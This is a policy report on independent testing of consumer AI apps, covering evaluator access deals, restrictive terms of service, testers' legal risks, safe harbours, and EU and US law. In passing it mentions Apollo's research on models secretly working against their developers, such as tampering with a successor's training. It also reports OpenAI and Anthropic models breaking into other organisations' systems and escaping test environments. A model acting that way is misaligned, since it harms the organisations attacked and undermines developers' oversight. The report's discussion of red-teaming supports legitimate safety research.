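Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". By October, both companies were seeking significant control over publication, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

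The fear is reasonable, because a group that works at several companies will learn things that each company's competitors want to know. But Reuters also reports that the information a company most wants to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. The November terms are a compromise in which OpenAI can request cuts to the evidence and evaluators can tell readers when the cuts matter.

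Critics also object to the limits on assessors' access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

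OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise, since Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion but welcomes the programme because the partners are credible and OpenAI started it voluntarily. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, so the gap may narrow.

Even full access would not guarantee useful results. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that access produces them. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them in public reports. Apollo warns that this work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

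The same method would work for apps. OpenAI could claim, for example, that ChatGPT's crisis banner appears whenever a user describes a plan for suicide, whatever else the message contains. Evaluators with test accounts could then try to disprove the claim, as Mount Sinai's researchers in effect did with their cases of suicidal thoughts.

Who counts as independent is also disputed. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which represents evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also objects that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

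His most relevant criticism here is that the standard cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage. Transluce hopes to return in 2027, and OpenAI will decide how much it sees, which gives Transluce a reason to stay on good terms even without payment. This doesn't show that Transluce will soften its findings, and its promise to publish which requests OpenAI refused is a real safeguard. But any group that depends on one company's permission faces the same pressure, and app testers would too if they got access through similar agreements.

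### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's arrangement raises a more obvious conflict of interest. It chose Accenture, a consulting company, to supply embedded evaluators, and will pay it at least $1 billion over five years. According to Constantin, Accenture is already the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that the money should come from pooled or government funds, but said neither source exists yet. OpenAI's deal with Transluce raises fewer concerns about payment.

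Anthropic has also worked with METR, but METR's November report was about the company's internal work, specifically how much AI was speeding up its development of new models. It is unclear whether Accenture's evaluators will look at the Claude app.

There is less public information about the other large companies, and none appears to have announced an embedded programme like OpenAI's. Meta let Apollo examine Muse Spark before launch and agreed to let the ICO monitor its Muse agent. Google commissioned Epoch AI's test of Deep Think, a rare case of a company arranging an outside evaluation of a feature that existed only in its app, but the test measured mathematical ability, not safety. It is unclear what xAI offers outside evaluators.

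### Severe risks first

It would be unfair to criticise these programmes for not testing apps, because they did not set out to do so. Apollo wants to know whether an AI system could secretly work against the people who build it. Some of the worst outcomes it considers, such as a misaligned model tampering with the training of its successor, could happen before any customer has used the model.

There is a good case for giving this work priority. Outsiders need OpenAI's help to study an unreleased model, but anyone with an account can test ChatGPT, even if slowly. Few people can do the embedded work, and Apollo is sending only six, so moving some of them to check how ChatGPT Voice talks to lonely users would probably be a poor use of their skills.

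However, testing apps would require mostly different people, such as doctors, child-safety specialists and consumer researchers. They would compete with Apollo for OpenAI engineers' time, and perhaps for computing, but not for the same jobs. Apollo argues for embedded work partly because many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. This argument also applies to apps. For a ChatGPT user, those controls include the router, the system prompt, the filters and the settings for teenagers.

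The current arrangements leave testing for most consumer harms to the companies' own staff and to outsiders without special access. These harms include unsafe health advice, emotional dependence on a voice or companion, weak protections for children, flattery that increases as the app stores more memories of a user, biased choices of news sources and products, and an agent's unintended mistakes with its user's money or messages. The Astra card shows that OpenAI tests for some of these itself, but nobody independent checks the results inside the product.

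OpenAI has one voluntary scheme that covers its products. In March 2026 it began paying outsiders who report safety problems, including prompt injection, according to *OpenAI Launches First AI Safety Bug Bounty Program Targeting Model Abuse*. SecurityBrief UK describes it as a separate public channel for failures that ordinary security programmes don't cover. The scheme suits a researcher who finds one striking failure, but it is much less useful for measuring how often ChatGPT Health underrates an emergency, because that requires hundreds of answers and produces an error rate rather than a bug to report.

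CAISI's testing of the released ChatGPT agent in 2025 is a better precedent. OpenAI could arrange similar testing for ChatGPT Health, with emergency doctors instead of security specialists. The priorities it published in September include testing under realistic conditions, but so far only for agents and their security controls.

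## What legal risks do outside testers run, and would a safe harbour remove them?

Testers the companies have not invited must use ordinary accounts, and each account comes with a contract. ChatGPT users agree to OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Claude users to Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and Gemini users to Google's *Terms of Service* (2026). Meta's *Terms of Service* cover Facebook and Messenger, and Meta AI has additional terms of its own. Grok's app and website are covered by the *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, the SpaceX company that now runs xAI's products.

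A tester who breaks these rules could lose the account or face a claim for breach of contract. In theory, a prosecutor or the company could also invoke computer-misuse law, or the copyright rules against breaking digital locks.

### What the contracts forbid

| Company | Version | Automated use and collection | Safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 January 2026 | Users may not "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" | Users may not bypass safeguards or rate limits |
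| Google | 30 July 2026, text for Denmark | Barred where a page's machine-readable instructions forbid it | No "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" outside Google's own testing programs |
| Anthropic | 8 October 2025 | No access "through automated or non-human means" without an API key or explicit permission | Users may not bypass protective measures |
| Meta | Copy from August 2026 | No collection "using automated means" without prior permission | Users may not get round technical limits on access |
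| SpaceXSI | 14 August 2026 | No bots and no scraping | Only "an official Red Team" or people with written consent may circumvent safeguards |

Anthropic's version is more than a year old but was still in place on 21 October 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that archives such contracts.

The bans on automation don't affect someone who types questions by hand, as Epoch AI and the Mount Sinai researchers did, but the rules on safety testing might. It is unclear, for example, whether Google would treat a question designed to tempt Gemini into flattery as adversarial prompting. Google's exception covers only its own programs, and SpaceXSI's requires the company's consent, so neither helps an evaluator who wants to work without company approval.

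The Stanford comparison of apps and APIs shows that ordinary research methods can conflict with AI companies' contracts. Its ChatGPT Enterprise accounts come under OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which forbid extracting data by any method "other than as permitted through the APIs". On a plain reading, that rules out the study's browser automation. Wang and colleagues released their tool with guidance to comply with the applicable terms, but anyone who followed it literally could not run the tool on ChatGPT or Claude without permission.

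Creating a test account can itself also break a company's rules. Meta allows each person one Facebook account, under the name they use in everyday life, and OpenAI requires accurate registration details. An adult who registers as a 14-year-old to check the protections for teenagers breaks such rules.

Anthropic's terms also include a much broader clause, which bars users from doing anything that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". An accurate study that found Claude giving bad medical advice would harm Anthropic's reputation. The company may never enforce the clause against such a study, but a cautious university lawyer would notice the risk.

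Grok on X falls under X's own terms, which ban jailbreaking and penalise scraping, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*. The article also quotes the Knight First Amendment Institute's view that the terms "will stifle independent research". Since November 2024 the penalty has been $15,000 for every million posts viewed in a day beyond the first million. This is a risk for anyone who wants to study the @grok bot's public output at scale.

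### Closed accounts and breach of contract

Account closure is the most likely punishment, because a company can impose it without going to court. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) let the company close an account without notice "at our sole discretion". OpenAI can close one if it determines that the user has broken its terms, and the user can appeal to its support team.

Testing AI products has already put people's access at risk. In September 2024, after users asked OpenAI's o1 model about its hidden reasoning, the company warned them that they could lose access. One of them was Marco Figueroa, who managed AI bug bounty programs at Mozilla. Around the start of 2024, Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen, who had been showing that its image generator could reproduce frames from films.

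A company can easily close a researcher's account, and doing so can end a study. If the account holds weeks of conversations meant to build up a chatbot's memory of an invented user, the researcher has to start again.

A lawsuit for breach of contract is less likely, partly because a few thousand questions do little measurable damage. But the contracts make the possible cost hard to predict. Anthropic's and SpaceXSI's consumer terms require users to cover the company's losses from a breach, including legal fees. OpenAI's terms require this only of businesses and organisations, which presumably include universities. SpaceXSI sends most disputes to courts in two Texas counties. OpenAI uses private arbitration but can ask a court to stop unauthorised use.

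OpenAI has used its terms against a tester in court, though only as an argument in its own defence. In February 2024, responding to The New York Times' copyright suit, it said the newspaper had broken the terms by using "deceptive prompts" to make ChatGPT reproduce articles.

### Three American cases

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law on hacking, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or "exceed authorized access", and also lets companies sue them. For years researchers feared that breaking a website's terms might make their access unauthorised, and therefore criminal.

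*Van Buren v. United States* greatly reduced that fear. A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for work. In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to enter that part of the computer, even though his purpose was improper. By that reasoning, a subscriber who opens ChatGPT with their own password and asks it unwelcome questions is not hacking. But the Court did not decide whether contracts, as well as technical barriers, can limit access.

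*Sandvig v. Barr* involved research closer to AI auditing. Researchers wanted to create fake profiles on job websites to test for discrimination, and sued the government because they feared prosecution for breaking the sites' terms. One of them was Christo Wilson, who later worked on the audit of Google's AI Overviews. In March 2020 John Bates, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that breaking a public website's terms in this way would not violate the Act. He then dismissed the case because the planned research was not a crime under the Act. Other courts may find his reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

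In *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*, filed in 2023, X sued the Center after it scraped posts from X and reported that hate speech was spreading there. X argued that the Center had broken its terms of service and cost it tens of millions of dollars in advertising. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". He held that X could not use a contract claim to recover money it had lost because advertisers read the reports. The computer-misuse claim also failed, because X had shown no technological harm. X appealed, so the ruling may not be final.

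The ruling should reassure researchers who publish unfavourable findings about a chatbot, because it suggests that a company can't recover damages for harm to its reputation by suing for breach of contract. It is less reassuring for a small group that can't afford a lawyer for the months before a judge dismisses the case.

Winning on hacking law may not protect testers either, because a company can still sue them for breach of contract. The data company hiQ persuaded an appeals court in 2022 that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate the Act, but it then lost on the contract claim, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against it. In *Meta v. Bright Data*, described in JD Supra's *Major Decision Affects Law of Scraping and Online Data Collection*, Meta argued that its terms banned scraping even by people who were logged out. The court rejected that argument in January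 2024. Meta's current terms ban automated collection whether or not the collector is logged in, although someone who never opened an account could still dispute having agreed to them.

The legal risk increases once a company tells a tester to stop. In 2016, an appeals court held that Power Ventures broke hacking law by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban is therefore in a much weaker position than one who only broke the terms of service.

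Since May 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research. The policy covers looking for security flaws, so it fits testing for prompt injection better than testing for bias or sycophancy. It does not stop a company from suing. There is no well-known case of a prosecutor charging someone for good-faith testing of a chatbot.

### The refused copyright exemption

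Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. In the round that ended in October 2024, supporters of AI testing asked for an exemption to protect research into bias and other harmful behaviour, because the existing exemption for security research might not cover it.

The Office refused the exemption. It concluded that section 1201 did not cause the researchers' main problems, such as closed accounts and restrictive terms, so being exempt from it would not solve them. It also doubted that methods such as jailbreaking legally count as bypassing a lock, since the tester is sending ordinary text to a system they are allowed to use.

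That reasoning is sound for someone typing prompts into an app, but less reassuring for someone whose software defeats bot detection. In December 2025 Google sued SerpApi, a company that sells scraped search results, and argued that getting past Google's anti-scraping system violated section 1201. SerpApi operates on a far larger scale than any academic audit, but the legal theory does not depend on scale. Researchers can lower this risk by solving bot-detection puzzles themselves, as those in the chatbot memory study did. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027, and the SerpApi case would give supporters of an exemption a better argument than they had in 2024.

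### Europe and the UK

European law gives testers more protection from prosecution over terms of service. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise access gained by breaching a security measure. Its preamble states that breaking a user policy or terms of service should not by itself create criminal liability. This answers much of the question the US Supreme Court left open, though each country applies the directive through its own criminal law.

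Belgium went further in 2023 and created a safe harbour in law for people who look for security weaknesses without the owner's permission, provided that they do no more than necessary and report what they find promptly. Like the American policy on prosecutions, it covers security flaws, and a chatbot that underestimates how serious an asthma attack is may not count as one.

UK law is stricter as written, because the Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no defence for research in the public interest and makes unauthorised access an offence even if it causes no damage. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. A tester with a valid account has a good argument that the access was authorised, but the Act gives no express protection if the company disagrees.

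The contracts are also less strict in Europe. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover the UK, contain the same ban on automated extraction, but OpenAI must act "reasonably and objectively" when it closes an account, and users can go to their local courts. For commercial or business use, however, California law applies and organisations must cover OpenAI's losses. SpaceXSI similarly limits its European consumer protections to people acting mainly outside their trade or profession. Researchers who test chatbots as part of their job may therefore lack these protections, even though they need them most.

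### The promise that researchers asked for

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith, public-interest research from lawsuits, as long as the researchers follow established practice for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from closure. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue does little to help them continue testing if the company closes their accounts.

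The paper's most important condition is that the company must not have "sole discretion" to decide who acted in good faith. According to Longpre and colleagues, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves at the time. A company that decides alone can protect the researchers it likes and withdraw protection after an embarrassing result. The paper suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers, or that an independent reviewer could hear appeals against suspensions.

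Longpre and many of the same researchers followed this in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which deals with what happens after a tester finds a flaw. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programs that cover more than security and include a safe harbour, and a shared centre that passes each report to every company the flaw may affect. The centre matters because a prompt that gets past one chatbot's safeguards often works on others, and the finder rarely knows whom to tell.

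Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI, for example, offers a bounty for safety problems. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a safe harbour for good-faith AI research. Customers that adopt it promise to treat such research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. Neither scheme is a general promise by the five companies to tolerate large independent studies of their apps.

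### What a safe harbour would change

| Risk | Has it reached AI testers? | Effect of a full safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Account closure | Yes | Removes it, if the promise covers accounts |
| Breach of contract | As an argument in court; X sued over research on posts | Removes the company's own claim |
| Computer-misuse law | No well-known case | Makes it very hard to call the access unauthorised |
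| Copyright locks | No well-known case | Removes the company's own claim |

A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. This matters most for agents, which act on other companies' websites. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet browser was shopping in customers' Amazon accounts. If a researcher tested a dot on a real shop's website, OpenAI's permission would not stop the shop from suing.

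A safe harbour would protect testers from punishment, but it would not make an app easier to measure. Mistral's free chatbot allowed about 25 messages a day, so one pass through the Stanford team's condensed set of questions would take 34 days. The tester would also have no way to reset an account to a known starting point, and no version identifier to show whether the product changed during the test.

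After trying to test health chatbots, Gorijavolu and colleagues therefore ask for more than a safe harbour. They want companies to publish stable version identifiers and to let independent teams run large tests under conditions equivalent to those in a browser, with rate limits, audit logs and privacy safeguards. They compare themselves to security researchers before safe harbours became normal, who did plainly useful work but had no reliable way to get permission for it.

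Even so, the promise alone would probably lead to more research. Wang and colleagues' tool already exists, and a university that won't let its staff use it under the current terms might allow it if the companies promised not to object. Nobody knows how many studies the terms have prevented, because researchers seldom report studies that their lawyers stopped.

### Would bad actors claim the label?

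Companies' main objection to a safe harbour is that people with bad intentions would call themselves researchers. Someone caught asking for help with a weapon could say they were testing the safeguards, and a competitor copying a model's answers could claim to be running a benchmark. If a company had to investigate every claim like this before closing an account, it would respond more slowly to real abuse.

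Supporters reply that the protection should depend on what people do, whatever they call themselves. A tester would have to stay within agreed limits, keep records, avoid other users' data and report dangerous findings to the company first. The company could still block a harmful answer or pause an account while someone checked. Requiring testers to register in advance with a university or another outside body would make it harder to pose as one, but it would exclude the ordinary users and independent developers who have found some of the most striking faults.

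The reply is convincing on copying. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is over 300 times as many exchanges as the Stanford study collected from all its apps. A limit on the number of exchanges could allow the study while excluding copying on the scale Anthropic described.

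The case for a safe harbour is weaker for tests involving weapons, because one successful answer may be enough to do harm, even if the tester reports it afterwards. But few of the tests that apps most need involve such requests. Testing whether a chatbot sends an asthma patient to hospital, flatters a user after a quarrel or cites one publisher too often gives nobody a dangerous capability. Companies could protect that work without making testers apply, and require registration only for attempts to extract dangerous information.

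## What can existing laws make companies open to testing?

A law can oblige a company to give testers access, whereas a safe harbour would only stop the company from punishing them. How much a law helps someone who wants to test an app depends on whether the law covers the app or only the model, who gets access, when that access starts, and whether anyone has used the law's powers.

As of December 2026, the European Commission has the strongest powers. It can order companies to open both models and apps to testing, but so far it has mainly asked for information. EU law also gives independent researchers a right to some data. The main American laws make companies publish or report information but give outside researchers no right to test anything.

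### The EU's power to test models

The EU's AI Act (2024) has separate rules for models and for the systems built on them, a distinction Wang and colleagues also draw. The Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether the company is obeying the Act, if the information it has requested from the company is not enough to tell. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most advanced models, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. For either purpose, the European Commission can demand access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

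The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out what that access can include. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, the servers that run it, and every level of access the company's own employees have. It can also set a minimum connection speed and make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. The company may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation.

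These terms would remove most of the obstacles that outside testers face. At ten queries a second, the Stanford team could run its full question set five times in four hours instead of 119 days.

Under Article 92, the Commission can demand access to a model even if it has no public API. Meta's Wonder Full runs only in Muse Code, but because it is a model, the Commission could demand a direct connection to it if Meta offers it in the EU. Dots and ChatGPT's memory are harder to bring under Article 92 because they are parts of a product, and the article covers only models.

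Only the AI Office and the experts it appoints can use this access. The Commission can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list or from the scientific panel. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically exclude an expert, but they could complicate appointing Apollo Research or Transluce, which have current arrangements with OpenAI. The experts must keep sensitive information confidential, so the public may learn little from their work.

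### Requests for information so far

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it can fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and that it can also fine them for blocking an evaluation. Before then, the EU depended on companies' cooperation. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it.

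On 24 August, the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that such requests are the foundation of the system because the AI Office can move on to an evaluation if the answers are insufficient.

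The EU AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. It had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, quotes Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen as saying that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

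*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December and could open formal proceedings that month. The AI Office does not appear to have ordered a compulsory evaluation of any model yet.

The first case may not be a good guide to how the Commission would treat apps. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the break-ins. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the doubt is whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. That doubt would not arise for an app that millions of Europeans already use.

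Staffing is a more practical limit. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They have to cover every general-purpose model in the EU, and will presumably examine the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons before those of flattery.

### A newer power over apps

The EU extended the AI Office's powers to apps in the summer of 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office alone enforces the AI Act for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI fit that description. The AI Office also covers AI built into the very large platforms and search engines designated under the Digital Services Act. According to Digital Policy Alert,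 these powers apply from 2 August 2026.

Under the new Article 75a, the AI Office can order a company to provide access to such a system and explain it, can inspect the company's premises in the EU, and can appoint independent experts and auditors, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*. The AI Office can act on its own initiative or after a complaint.

Article 75a also gives the AI Office the power, taken from the EU's general product-safety rules, to obtain samples of a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. Those rules were written with physical products such as toasters and toys in mind, but the power seems to cover a test account on ChatGPT. If so, the AI Office could legally do what OpenAI's terms forbid academics to do.

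But the AI Office can use these powers only to enforce the AI Act, which places few duties on an ordinary chatbot. A chatbot must tell people they are dealing with AI. The Act also bans certain harmful practices, such as manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities. The stricter duties for "high-risk" systems would give inspectors more to check, but the Omnibus postponed many of them by 16 months, as Cooley explains.

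Suppose a European researcher found that a chatbot's crisis banner disappeared whenever a user mentioned normal blood results, as Mount Sinai's team found in ChatGPT Health. The researcher could report the fault through the complaint tool that the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes. The AI Office would then have to connect it to a duty in the Act, and no duty simply requires a chatbot to respond well to someone at risk of suicide. A companion app that exploited lonely teenagers to keep them talking would be an easier case.

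Like the power in Article 92, this one belongs to the regulator. A researcher can complain, or apply to become one of the AI Office's experts, but cannot demand access. The AI Office does not appear to have used this power so far to open a consumer app to testing.

### The Code of Practice

Companies can show that they comply with the Act's rules for models by following a Code of Practice. Its drafters describe it as "a voluntary tool" in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

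The Code comes closest to requiring independent evaluation. Companies that sign it must have qualified outsiders assess their most advanced models for systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The outsiders should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

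A company can skip the outside assessment if its model is as safe as one that has already proved safe, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception is a weakness while few groups can do the work. It is also unsettled who counts as qualified, and the European Commission has been consulting experts on the requirements.

Signatories to the Code also agree to give some independent evaluators free access to models already on the market, and not to retaliate against them legally or technically for testing that follows set rules. This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but the company selects the evaluators, using criteria it must publish.

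The Code focuses on models and on four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Evaluators studying manipulation could examine AI companions or persuasive voices. Unsafe health advice, biased sources and failed parental controls mostly fall outside the Code.

The AI Office is now considering embedded assessments as well. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to a workshop in January 2027. Its questions include how long evaluators should stay, what they may publish and when a company may redact their findings. OpenAI and its assessors had to negotiate these points privately, so European guidance could strengthen the evaluators' position. However, the call concerns systemic risks from models, not everyday harms from apps.

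### ChatGPT as a search engine

Of these laws, only the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) currently gives independent researchers an enforceable right to information from AI apps. It places extra duties on online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as "very large".

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It will have to assess and reduce risks, including those to children, users' physical and mental well-being, and elections.

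It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the 159.1 million Europeans who use ChatGPT's search function are only part of its audience. Many conversations never involve a web search. The designation does not appear to separate search from chat, and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but the Commission has not settled the point.

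The answer would greatly affect what evaluators can study. If the duties cover only search, researchers can ask which news sites ChatGPT cites in Germany, but perhaps not how it talks to someone with delusions. A single chat can include both search and other kinds of conversation, so OpenAI would have to decide where search ends.

Other AI products come under the DSA because they are part of a designated service. Google's AI Overviews are part of Google Search, and the @grok bot is part of X. A Commission source told Agence Europe that ChatGPT would have been treated differently if it had been built into a social network, as Grok is. Claude is not part of a designated service and does not appear to have been designated itself.

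Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data. Under the first, Article 40(4), a researcher at a research organisation can apply to a national regulator for data that a company does not publish. For ChatGPT that would be the Irish media regulator, because OpenAI runs its European service from Ireland. The project must help people understand systemic risks in the EU or judge whether the company's measures against them work. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets.

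Article 40(12) covers data already publicly accessible on the service. It does not require the same vetting, and both non-profit groups and universities can use it.

Researchers have begun to use the first route to study AI products. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using it to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites. The Commission has also enforced the second route, fining X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. One of its objections was that X's terms barred eligible researchers from scraping.

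OpenAI's terms contain a similar ban on automated extraction. From January 2027, OpenAI may have to make an exception for researchers who qualify under Article 40(12), at least for anything on ChatGPT that counts as publicly accessible. That could be very little, since most answers appear in private conversations. It is also unclear whether an answer that ChatGPT generates for a logged-out visitor is public data, because it doesn't exist until the visitor asks.

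### Data is not permission to test

A right to data lets researchers see what has already happened on a service, whereas a test lets them see what happens under conditions they choose. The crisis banner shows why this difference matters.

With data from OpenAI, a researcher might learn that the banner appeared in, say, 80% of the conversations that the company's own systems had flagged for suicide risk. No outside test could measure that rate. But the people who saw the banner would differ from those who didn't in age, wording, language and the length of the chat, and any of those differences could explain why it appeared for some and not others.

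Mount Sinai's researchers could identify the blood results as the trigger because they had sent the same message with and without those results. A log would have contained such a pair of messages only if two real users had happened to write them.

Tests can also look for failures before they harm anyone. A tester can ask a new product 500 dangerous questions on the day it launches, whereas researchers who request data have to wait for users to ask such questions and for a regulator to process the application. Usage data is better for finding rare faults, because ChatGPT's users send it far more messages in a minute than the Stanford team sent in eleven weeks.

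Data access and testing work best together. Researchers could find in the data that teenagers' late-night conversations end badly more often than others, then run tests that vary the time, the stated age and the memory settings to find out why. Article 40 provides for access to the data, but a researcher who wants to run the tests still needs an account and has to accept the company's terms.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does provide for testing by outside auditors and experts. Very large services must pay for an independent audit every year, and the audit rules allow experiments on their algorithms. The company chooses the auditor, who checks whether the company has met its legal duties. The European Commission can also order access to a service's algorithms and appoint outside experts to examine them. ChatGPT has not yet had its first audit, and outside studies have found gaps in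 the data that older platforms provide under Article 40, so a legal right may take years to become useful.

### American laws about disclosure

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers the most advanced models. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, and explain how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators.

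Releasing a model only in an app counts as a release under SB 53, so a developer cannot avoid the duty to report by withholding an API. But a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Earlier drafts of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before it passed.

Outsiders can still check a company's conduct against its published plan. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own plan required. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the plan. Because of SB 53, the dispute was about a possible breach of law and not only a broken promise.

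New York's RAISE Act sets similar duties for large developers from 1 January 2027. They will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53. The state is also creating an office to oversee them. Like SB 53, the Act concentrates on catastrophic risks and does not give independent researchers access to models.

California's SB 243 applies to apps that offer companion chatbots, which it defines broadly enough to include some general assistants that can sustain a relationship with a user. Since January 2026, operators have had to maintain and publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If they know that a user is a child, they must also remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human. From July 2027, they must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service.

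That number alone will be of limited use, because a company that reports 10,000 referrals might have caught nearly everyone at risk or missed most of them. To find out, someone would have to test the chatbot with messages that should lead to a referral, and SB 243 gives nobody the right to do so. An early version of the bill required regular third-party audits, but the final law does not. It does let people who have been harmed sue, and a court could then order the company to hand over internal test results.

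In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media backed a California ballot measure that would have required independent child-safety audits of chatbots, with the results going to the state's attorney general. No state appears to have such a requirement in force yet.

### Demands from the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can demand information without a new AI law. In September 2025 it sent orders to seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions: Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how the companies test for harm to children before and after release, how they enforce age limits and how they make money from engagement. These questions cover the product, including the parts that an API test leaves out.

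The orders used a power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had taken the more adversarial step of subpoenaing Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards.

Both kinds of demand give the agency access to documents, including unpublished tests. The FTC must keep trade secrets confidential, so outside researchers may see only a summary, if anything. The agency also depends on what the companies chose to measure. If nobody at a company has checked whether memory makes its chatbot more flattering, the documents will not show whether it does.

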